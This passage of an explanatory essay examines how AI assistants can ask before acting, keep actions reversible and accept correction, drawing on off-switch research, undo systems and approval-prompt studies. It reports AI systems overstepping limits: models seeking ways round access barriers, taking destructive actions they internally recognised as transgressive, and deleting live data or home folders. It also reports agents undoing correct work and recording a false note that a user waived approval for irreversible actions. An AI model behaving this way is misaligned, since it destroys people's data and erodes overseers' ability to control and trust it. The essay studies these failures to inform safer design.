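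A model also has to act on the signs it recognises. In another of OpenAI's tests, models ran into an explicit barrier while working, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards it adds to its products.

Anthropic's models have similarly improved but still sometimes fail. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. In June 2026 it wrote that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 overall but still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goals. Its researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A better detector inside the model would not have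 prevented them, but one outside it could have paused them until a person had reviewed them.

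## Can asking first take the place of correction?

Suppose the assistant had asked the mother, before tidying the family's files, whether it could delete forty scans of handwritten recipe cards now that it had a typed copy. She would have said no, the scans would have stayed in their folder, and the assistant would have learned what her correction later taught it. Because the lesson comes before the act, asking also works for actions that nobody can undo. If the assistant had shown the father its letter to his sister, he would have struck out the sentence about his treatment, and she would still not know that he was ill.

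A question can also settle what a correction leaves ambiguous, such as whether the mother valued the handwriting or the extra files.

The difficulty is knowing when to ask. An assistant with ten misunderstandings could replace ten mistakes with ten questions, but it doesn't know which of its beliefs are wrong. If it has a thousand beliefs about the family and checks them all, 990 of the questions are unnecessary. If it asks only when it is unsure, it won't ask about the recipe cards, because it is sure the typed copy is enough.

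### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do in the agent's current situation. The agent makes T decisions, starts with no knowledge of its world, is never reset, and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same place. In the Heaven or Hell problem, where a single blind choice decides everything that follows, the agent can ask the mentor at the first step.

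The researchers set two goals. The average regret per decision should shrink towards zero, and so should the share of decisions on which the agent asks. An agent could meet only the first goal by always asking, or only the second by never asking.

To meet both, the agent has to reuse old answers in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the situations are similar:

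harm from reusing an answer ≤ L × distance between the two situations

L is a constant that limits how quickly the right action can change from one situation to the next. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor way to describe the spots, and a better description would place these two far apart. The agent needs to measure the distance between situations, but it doesn't need to know L.

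At each decision, the agent follows three steps:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do.
2. Among its stored answers, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor did that same thing.
3. If that situation is more than a set distance ε away, it asks, does what the mentor shows, and stores the answer. Otherwise it acts on its prediction.

Suppose the mother has shown the assistant how to decline a neighbour's invitation by mentioning a dental appointment from the calendar. The assistant now has to decline a visit from the aunt, and the calendar shows that the father has treatment then. If the assistant's description of a situation includes how private the appointment is, it treats the two letters as very different and asks first. If the description includes only that the calendar is full, it treats them as similar and tells the aunt about the illness without asking.

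### Three steps to the guarantee

The proof starts from methods that predict a mentor's actions and are told the right answer after every decision. These methods make few mistakes if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known and sufficiently simple set of policies. Plaut and colleagues first show that the agent needs answers for only a random sample of its decisions. Suppose a method makes at most 20 mistakes over 1,000 decisions when it gets every answer. An agent that faces 10,000 decisions and asks about a random tenth of them then makes at most about 200 mistakes on average.

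Any of those 200 mistakes could still be a disaster, so the second step adds the check for unfamiliar situations. The agent can now act on a wrong prediction only if the mentor took the same action in a situation at most ε away, which limits the harm from each mistake to L × ε. If L is 1 and ε is 0.0001, 200 mistakes add at most 0.02 to the total risk of catastrophe.

An agent could avoid catastrophe by achieving nothing, so the third step proves that any method with this kind of guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Because the agent's actions almost always have the same consequences as the mentor's, it reaches much the same situations and has much the same opportunities. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the bound from the second step, or about 200 points out of a possible 10,000 in this example.

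A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but requires more questions. With the best balance that Plaut and colleagues found, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

apart from constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many separate measurements it takes to describe a situation. Because the exponent is below 1, the share of decisions that need a question eventually falls to zero. The table shows how slowly it falls if the constants are set to 1.

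| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Questions as a share of a million decisions | Decisions needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent needs a stored answer near every situation it might meet. If ten evenly spaced answers cover a line, the same spacing takes a hundred answers for a square and ten billion for a ten-dimensional space. A letter to a relative surely differs from other letters in more than ten ways. At 200 decisions a day, the family's assistant would take nearly 14 years to make a million decisions. With ten dimensions, it could still ask about more than half of them without violating the guarantee.

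These are upper limits, and an assistant whose work is repetitive could need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent earlier examples so it doesn't have to ask about the whole range of situations. They also say their method isn't ready for practical use. It relies on measuring distances perfectly, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. An assistant whose description of the recipe scans leaves out the handwriting would treat them as ordinary duplicates and ask nothing.

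### What the mentor has to do well

An agent can do better than its mentor if it knows that the mentor is safe. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the mentor never enter a trap and have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how its world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random, in proportion to how probable it seems, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, because then the action can't be a trap. Otherwise, it lets the mentor choose and updates its list based on what the mentor does.

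If the mother files papers slowly and in a muddled order but never throws away an only copy, the assistant can learn from her which actions are safe and combine them into a much faster routine. As the assistant plans further ahead, its average regret compared with the best possible policy shrinks towards zero. If the planning horizon grows from 10,000 steps to a million, the limit on the number of questions rises only about threefold. But the limits on both regret and questions also include a factor equal to the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. That factor is about 32,000 for 1,000 hypotheses, which is very few for a world with people in it. Kosoy's proof also covers only a finite number of situations.

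Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) allows for a far wider range of possible worlds. The agent keeps its most probable theories of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these theories predicts, and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst result, or when every plan has a worst result of zero.

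The main safety proof works like the argument about curiosity, but with a possible disaster in place of a possible reward. Suppose the assistant has never seen anyone delete a handwritten page. Its experience fits the real world and a world in which everything becomes worthless once someone deletes one equally well. If the assistant is pessimistic enough to keep the second theory, the worst-case value of deleting the page is zero, so it does something else or asks. The same reasoning covers any unprecedented event that isn't too complex to detect, even if nobody has thought to describe it.

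Such protection requires extreme pessimism. If the agent gives the second theory an initial probability of one in a thousand, the theories it considers must cover 99.999% of its belief to guarantee a 99% chance that it never causes the event first. The protection also covers only events without a precedent. Once the mother deletes one handwritten shopping list, it no longer covers deleting handwriting in general, only a narrower event such as deleting her mother's handwriting. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, but they can't say how soon. Nobody could run the full method on a real computer.

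In all three designs, the mentor chooses an action. Most real assistants propose an action and ask a person to approve it, and judging a proposal is sometimes harder than choosing an action. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never have taken. The mother would not have mentioned her husband's treatment in a letter of her own, but she might miss a mention of it on the second page of the assistant's draft.

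### Why the reason to ask can fade

Researchers have also studied whether an assistant that wants to serve its principal has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. If the person knows what she wants, she allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot never does worse by asking. When it would otherwise have acted, the gain is

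value of asking = chance that the action is bad × average loss if it is

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. There is a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel, with an average loss of 20, so asking first adds 8 by avoiding that loss. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking adds only 0.5.

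The assistant still has a reason to ask, but only because the game has no penalty for questions. If interrupting Alice lowers her utility by 1, the assistant should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second.

A large potential loss can make a question worth asking even when the assistant is confident. Suppose deleting the recipe scans gains the family $10 in tidiness if they don't care about the handwriting, and costs them $490 overall if they do. An assistant that sees a 1% chance that they care should value the question at $4.90. But the real assistant was certain that the scans were worth almost nothing, so by its own estimate the question was worth nothing.

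A confident assistant therefore has no reason to ask, whether or not its confidence is justified. Nothing is lost if it is justified, but otherwise the assistant acts on a mistake that a question would have exposed. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines games in which an AI system has a 10% chance of pursuing a wrongly specified goal and doesn't suspect that this is possible. In some of these games, the person can expect to lose overall whatever she does.

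Developers can't solve this by making an assistant doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to accept oversight but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

Unreliable answers further weaken the reason to ask. Neth supposes that Alice sometimes says the opposite of what she wants, because she misspeaks, deceives herself or has some reason to mislead. In the second hotel example, if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better, by its own estimate, by booking without asking. It could ask and then decide for itself, but this doesn't help Alice much. If 2% of her answers are wrong and she says no, the assistant calculates a 16% chance that she really wants the hotel. Booking is then worth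 about 2.8 on average, so it books anyway.

The result is different for the recipe cards. If there is a 1% chance that the family cares and answers are wrong 5% of the time, asking is worth about $9.16 on average, compared with $5 for deleting immediately. A permanent loss justifies asking even a fallible person, provided that the assistant gives the loss some probability. Neth points out that this condition brings back the original problem. An uncertain assistant was attractive because nobody had to specify people's preferences correctly in advance, but now somebody has to give it sensible starting beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

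### A question that leaves out the facts

Even a perfectly rational principal can answer badly if she doesn't know what the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its deletion program is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the program in each.

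| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

A helpful assistant can have a good reason not to ask. If it always asks only "Shall I run it?", a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the modern one, the average rises to 1.75.

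If the assistant tells the user which program it has, the user can make the right choice every time, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can share everything it has observed, the other side can safely make every decision. They also found cases where a little more communication made the assistant defer less, so a developer can't assume that extra detail will always help.

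The family's assistant has the same choice of wording. Asking "May I delete 40 duplicate files?" encourages the mother to say yes. The assistant could instead ask "May I delete 40 scans of handwritten recipe cards and keep the typed text?", which gives her the information she needs to refuse.

### Do people answer well?

Some people shouldn't be asked at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. An adult is a better judge, but a tired or distracted adult may still approve something dangerous.

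Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of this so far. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, which showed them approval prompts as they worked. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

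The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, a separate program that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the total to just 943.

Testers also did worse as they answered more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

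Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced that the check would replace most prompts by default, so other researchers should repeat the study. The testers had none of their own files at risk and may have been less careful than a family with its only photographs. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, which makes them well suited to an automated check. A program can detect that a command would wipe a disk, but it can't detect that the father's sister hasn't heard about his illness unless somebody provides that information. The check still missed about one in nine of the planted commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

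Figures from ordinary use also suggest that people stop reading prompts. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the proposed actions are probably harmless. But by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

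Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, every prompt takes five seconds to answer, and people stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Over 10,000 prompts, they spend nearly 14 hours answering and stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. They may find more wrong with plans than with single commands, or they may read plans more closely, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, users do change what the assistant does when it asks this kind of question. A plan comes before any work is done and describes the result in terms the user cares about. The mother can judge "replace the handwritten recipes with typed ones" more easily than a command that lists forty file names.

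### Asking only about lasting actions

Developers can reduce the number of prompts by reserving them for actions that look irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files for its user. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks before any action labelled always, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with any labelled never, such as scrolling down a page. Clicking a button is labelled maybe, because it could open a menu or place an order. For actions with this label, a language model decides whether the particular action needs the user's approval.

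The first stage is quick and predictable, and the second adds the model's judgement when the type of action doesn't provide enough information. The system still depends on its labels and on that judgement, and agents often misjudge irreversibility.

Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, using it to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium tickets. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Half thought it needless to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they could easily reverse, though two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to approve a change of plan they had just asked for. Four wanted an option besides yes and no that let them say what to do instead.

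The third option, editing, helps the assistant learn the father's preferences. If he can only reject the letter to his sister, his rejection doesn't show whether he objects to the refusal, the tone or the mention of his treatment. An edit shows which sentence he removed.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much an agent could gain by occasionally asking for help, with a language model playing the user. The agent completed 30.3% of a set of research tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about them. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, usually once. The questions account for only part of the gain, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied an answer when the agent had none. The agent also asked for help because it was stuck, and an assistant that misunderstands its principal's values usually isn't stuck.

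### What to ask about, and how often

A principal's attention is limited, so an assistant should save its questions for what only she can tell it. An automated check can screen every action for dangerous commands. The mother is more likely to know whether the handwriting matters, and only the father can decide who should know about his health. If the assistant asks the wrong family member, it may get a confident answer from someone who had no right to give it.

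The value of a question also depends on how carefully the person reads it:

net value = chance of loss × size of loss × chance that the answer prevents it − cost of interrupting

Suppose the recipe scans carry a 1% chance of losing $490, and an interruption costs the mother 50 cents. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth $4.40 after subtracting the cost of the interruption. If she catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, it is worth 17 cents. At the 5% rate from the end of long sessions, the interruption costs more than the question saves. A trivial question therefore does more harm than taking a few seconds of her time, because it makes her less likely to read the important one properly.

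The assistant may have few irreversible actions to ask about. If it takes 200 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, it has one or two questions a day, which the mother can consider properly. If it mostly answers letters and 20% of its actions are irreversible, it has 40 questions a day, close to the number at which the testers had almost stopped noticing danger. It then has to ask about kinds of action instead of individual ones. One question, such as "May I give a reason when I decline an invitation, and are there any reasons I should keep private?", could settle hundreds of letters.

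A broad answer can't cover everything, because the mother may not think of her husband's treatment when she gives it. The assistant should still ask separately before an action that would cause a lasting loss her answer didn't clearly cover. It can save less urgent questions for one evening message. Two of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI preferred to get their questions together. The mother would also have time to read the questions before anything was sent or deleted.

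## Can actions be made reversible before they are taken?

Asking the principal before acting takes up their attention even when the assistant was about to do the right thing. If the assistant can make the action reversible instead, it can go ahead, and the principal has to respond only when something is wrong. Most techniques for making actions reversible are older than AI assistants.

| Technique | What the software does | Family mistake it makes correctable | When it fails |
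|---|---|---|---|
| **Saved copy** | Records the current state before changing it | Marking the mother's whole inbox as read | The copy leaves something out, such as the teacher's comments |
| **Soft deletion** | Hides an item and erases it only later | Deleting the recipe scans | Nobody notices before the final erasure |
| **Staging area** | Holds finished changes until someone releases them | Sending away the daughter's laptop with the broken ones | The person releases everything without looking |
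| **Delayed sending** | Holds a message for a set time, then sends it | Telling the aunt about the illness | Nobody reads the message in time |
| **Trial run** | Lists what a command would do without doing it | Emptying the wrong folder | The list doesn't show what the files mean to anyone |
| **Test environment** | Lets the assistant practise on a separate copy | Using a faulty rule for sorting files | The copy lacks something that matters, such as real relatives |

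A trial run might have prevented two of the accidents described earlier. The agent that followed links out of a test folder would have listed about 48,000 live files, and the Mythic Society's agent would have listed whole drives instead of a few temporary folders. A test environment protects real data only if the assistant can't reach that data from inside it. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it found the token that let it delete the live database.

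Soft deletion has an important advantage over asking first because it doesn't depend on the assistant knowing which files matter. An assistant that is sure the recipe scans are worthless won't ask about them, but if it moves everything it deletes to a holding folder, the scans survive.

Somebody still has to notice the mistake in time. If the family has a 20% chance each day of spotting a particular mistake, they have a 79% chance of catching it within a week and a 99.9% chance within 30 days. Storing deleted files for 30 days costs almost nothing, but the aunt can't wait a month for a reply. If the assistant holds the reply for one day, the family will catch only one such mistake in five. The few seconds that many email programs allow for cancelling a message are even less useful, because they only help senders who notice their own mistakes, and the assistant doesn't know it has made one.

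Keeping copies can also cause harm. If the father deletes a hospital letter from the shared computer, soft deletion keeps it there for another 30 days, and his children might find it. The assistant therefore needs to be able to delete things permanently, and should ask before doing so.

### Agents with a built-in undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent attempts repairs, and a separate undo agent reverses the attempts that fail. Each attempt has three steps:

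1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands and keeps a list of what each one changed.
3. It compares the severity of the fault before and after. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent works back through the list in reverse order.

Severity is a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

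In one example, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and undoing the update returns it to 15. The system keeps an attempt only if the severity is no higher than before and otherwise restores the earlier level, so the fault can never end up worse than it started, however many attempts the system makes. This guarantee holds only between attempts, so customers may still suffer while the severity is at 30.

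The proof assumes that undoing works perfectly and that nobody else changes the system in the meantime. To make the first assumption more plausible, STRATUS blocks any action that has no matching undo and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

Using the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed repairs and try again. It solved three when it could try again without undoing, and two when it had only a single attempt. Retrying without undo helped little because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. With undo and retries, STRATUS was slow, taking about 13 minutes per problem compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. The test was small and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the difference may be smaller for current models.

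STRATUS can decide for itself when to undo an action because it has a good measure of failure, which the family's assistant lacks. If the assistant measured success by how much clutter it removed, it would count deleting the recipe scans as an improvement and keep the change. Only a person who knows what the scans mean can tell it to reverse the deletion.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design for agents on personal computers. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, a component called Chronicle saves a copy that the agent can't alter, and the user can later decide whether to restore it. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest copies as soon as it reaches either limit, and an agent deletes 150 files in an afternoon, the first 50 copies will be gone by evening.

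Parallax blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks, but that result measures the checks it makes before an action. Fokou didn't measure how well its rollback works. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers often describe methods for rolling back an agent's actions but almost never measure whether those methods work.

POLAR scores how reversible an agent's proposed action is before the agent takes it. Its developers list by hand which tools can reverse which others. POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and blocks the action if it finds none or if the sequence scores too low. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better at the airline,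 by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but five did worse at the shop, where most of the actions POLAR blocked were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have been entitled to request.

POLAR's gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. For one model in the airline setting, a version of POLAR that blocked nearly every change improved the score by 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080. Kang and colleagues also never ran the undo sequences that POLAR found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

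### Effects outside the system

None of these systems can take back something that has reached another person or company. Chen and colleagues name outside interactions as an obstacle to perfect undoing, and POLAR gives actions with outside effects a score of zero. Fokou acknowledges that Chronicle can't reverse a sent email and recommends human approval for such actions. *ACRFence* (2026) calls this a case of the "output commit problem", a long-standing difficulty in computing in which a system can return to a saved state but can't retract what it has already sent.

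Restoring a saved state can even repeat an outside effect. Suppose the assistant pays a $400 deposit on a holiday cottage, and the mother then restores the computer to that morning's state to fix an unrelated problem. The cottage's owner has the money, but the assistant's record of the payment is gone, so the assistant pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's surroundings but keeps a memory of what the agent tried before. Without that memory, the agent would also lose what it learned from the mistake.

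An assistant may not know whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when another company's system carries out a request but the confirmation is lost. Agents using two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. If the software repeated the request, it duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. Keeping a log on the agent's own computer reduced this only to 52%, because such a log records what the agent requested, not whether the other system did it.

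A better solution is to give each request a unique label, called an idempotency key, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the three tasks where the receiving system supported such keys, agents recovered every time and duplicated nothing. But keys would not help with the letter to the aunt, and they work only if the receiving system supports them. Half of the systems in the test had no protection against duplicates.

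### When undoing destroys something

Suppose the assistant rewrites the family's shared plan for August, and the daughter then adds the dates of her summer course. The mother dislikes the assistant's changes and restores yesterday's copy, which removes the daughter's dates along with the assistant's changes.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small text files, comparing three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The simplest restores the whole saved copy. A more cautious method does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and is meant to remove only the agent's changes. Each method gave the same result on all four test files.

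| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody edits the file** | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| **Someone edits another paragraph** | Later work erased | File left for a person to sort out | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| **Someone edits the same line** | Later work erased | File left for a person to sort out | File left for a person to sort out |

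Restoring the whole copy always succeeds by the planning definition, because it returns the file to its exact state before the agent acted. Similarly, in a database, an agent added a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action removed both. A check that compared the database before the action and after the undo would have found no difference. But the family wants the plan as it would be now if the assistant had never touched it, and that version may never have been saved.

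Even a documented undo can be incomplete. Programmers use a tool called Git to record versions of their work and merge changes made by different people. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool record a version while a merge was in progress, then followed the documented procedure for undoing that step. This restored the files but not the markers Git uses to track an unfinished merge. In another test, a colleague recorded a version after the agent did. Because the undo command reverses the latest step regardless of who took it, it removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

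The results show that an assistant should check what has changed since its mistake before reversing it. They don't measure how often an undo fails in ordinary use, because Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular weaknesses.

An agent can also do serious damage while cleaning up. In August 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped their home folder after they asked it to back up their system. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent confused two ways of writing the same folder's address, concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place, and ran a command that permanently deletes a folder and everything in it. The account rests on that one user's post. If the agent had instead moved the supposed backup to a holding folder, the developer could have moved it back.

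### Undoing work that was right

An assistant can also do harm by reversing something that was never a mistake. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct, finished work and then falsely blamed it for a later problem. They built 365 tasks in which the agent could find evidence supporting the work but couldn't access the facts that would settle whether it had caused the problem. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

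All 14 models tested sometimes damaged the correct work. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would take down the site's secure connections, but removed it anyway. The stronger models often failed in this way, finding the evidence in favour of the work but acting against it.

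Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards with two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3.

| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| **None** | 41.9% |
| **An instruction not to reverse verified work without new evidence that the agent can check** | 13.2% |
| **A block on destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time** | 11.9% |
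| **The same block, switched on only when the agent seems to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence** | 10.8% |

All the accusations in the test were false, so it can't show whether these safeguards would also make agents resist justified complaints, which could do more harm than the safeguards prevent. Suppose the family makes 100 complaints and 90 are justified. At the rates in the table, requiring evidence or a second confirmation would reduce the number of false complaints that lead to damage from about four to one. But if it also led the assistant to dismiss one justified complaint in ten, nine real mistakes would go uncorrected.

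The assistant should demand evidence only for claims about facts. If the mother says that the assistant deleted her tax return while tidying, it can look for the return before reversing a week's work. If she says that she wants to keep the handwritten recipes, her word is the best evidence, and asking her to prove it would defeat the purpose of correction. The assistant can ask for a second confirmation in both cases, because she can confirm either a fact or a preference.

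### Whether an undo encourages carelessness

People and agents may take more risks when they know they can undo a mistake. Some extra boldness is reasonable, as a simple formula shows:

total harm = number of mistakes × share that nobody reverses in time × average loss

If the family reverses 90% of the assistant's mistakes in time, the assistant would have to make more than ten times as many mistakes to leave them worse off than with no undo. But the family can reverse a mistake only if they know about it. In a small test of reversible actions by Zhao and colleagues, most agents that went ahead despite signs of a second match told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

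The greater danger is that an agent will carry habits from reversible tasks over to irreversible ones. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file the user had added to a development machine that morning. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note that this user doesn't want to be asked for approval, "even for irreversible actions", though the user never said so.

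The mother could make the same mistake. If she has been recovering files from the bin for a year, she may stop reading the letters in the outbox too, although she can't recover a sent letter from the bin. The tests of STRATUS, Parallax and POLAR measured software, so they don't show how likely this is. With letters, close to 100% of mistakes are irreversible, so each extra mistake does its full harm. The assistant can at least keep its own notes narrow, for example by writing "She doesn't want to confirm deletions that go to the bin", which covers only what she agreed to and not the letters.

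## Does preferring reversible actions make an assistant too timid to be useful?

An assistant that acts freely only when someone can undo the result will sometimes hold back unnecessarily. It may ask the mother whether to post a birthday card that she obviously wanted posted, or wait so long for her answer that the card arrives late. Economists studied the same trade-off in the 1970s in decisions about forests.

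The case for not logging a redwood forest until people know more about its value goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Suppose a planner replaces every uncertain value with its average and picks the option that looks best. Henry proved that this planner will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk, because the averages leave out the chance to choose again with better information.

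### An example with numbers

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the mother wants a certain action. It is worth 100 to her if she does and costs her 300 if she doesn't. Asking her first costs 10. The average results are:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20
- asking first: 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

Now suppose she can undo an unwanted action at a loss of 20. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, which is higher than the expected value of asking.

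| | The mistake is permanent | She can undo it for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | 20 | 76 |
| **Ask first** | 70 | 70 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that reasoned like Henry's planner would act without asking, because acting is worth 20 on average, which is better than doing nothing. Asking first would have earned 50 more. But an assistant that always asked would earn 6 less than it could each time the action was easily undone, and one that refused to act would do worst of all.

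The general rule is to act without asking when

chance of a mistake × loss left after the best repair < cost of asking

In the example, the expected loss from acting without asking is 60 if the mistake is permanent and 4 if she can undo it, compared with 10 for asking. Acting and asking break even when a mistake leaves a loss of 50 after repair. Reversibility matters only because it reduces this remaining loss. If undoing the action meant a loss of 60, the assistant should ask, even though the action is reversible.

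The rule assumes that the mother answers correctly and soon enough for the action to keep its value. If she stopped only 13.6% of unwanted actions, as the testers did in Anthropic's August 2026 study, asking would yield about 18, slightly less than acting at once. The figure of 76 assumes that she always notices a mistake in time. If she misses one, she loses the full 300, so she must catch at least 89% of the mistakes for relying on the undo to be better than asking.

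The economists' argument makes a similar assumption about where knowledge comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume information about a development arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds it. But an assistant may learn nothing by waiting if nobody tells it anything. Sometimes the mother won't know what she wants until she has seen a result, and then they both learn more from a reversible trial than from a pause.

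The argument does not favour waiting forever either. In Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an investor should commit once further delay would cost more than the expected information is worth. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for extra caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

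### Penalties for closing off possibilities

The rule depends on an estimate of how likely a mistake is, and an assistant that has misjudged what its principal values will get that estimate wrong. Some researchers have therefore tried to make agents cautious without telling them what people value. They reduce the agent's reward whenever an action closes off possibilities, whatever those possibilities are.

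Penalizing irreversible actions is more flexible than banning them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban would stop it from breaking any eggs. With a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, but saving a few seconds on the way to the kitchen can't justify breaking a vase.

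Their measure, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. For each possible state s, it uses a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get there:

penalty = average over all s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β times this penalty, where the constant β sets how cautious it is.

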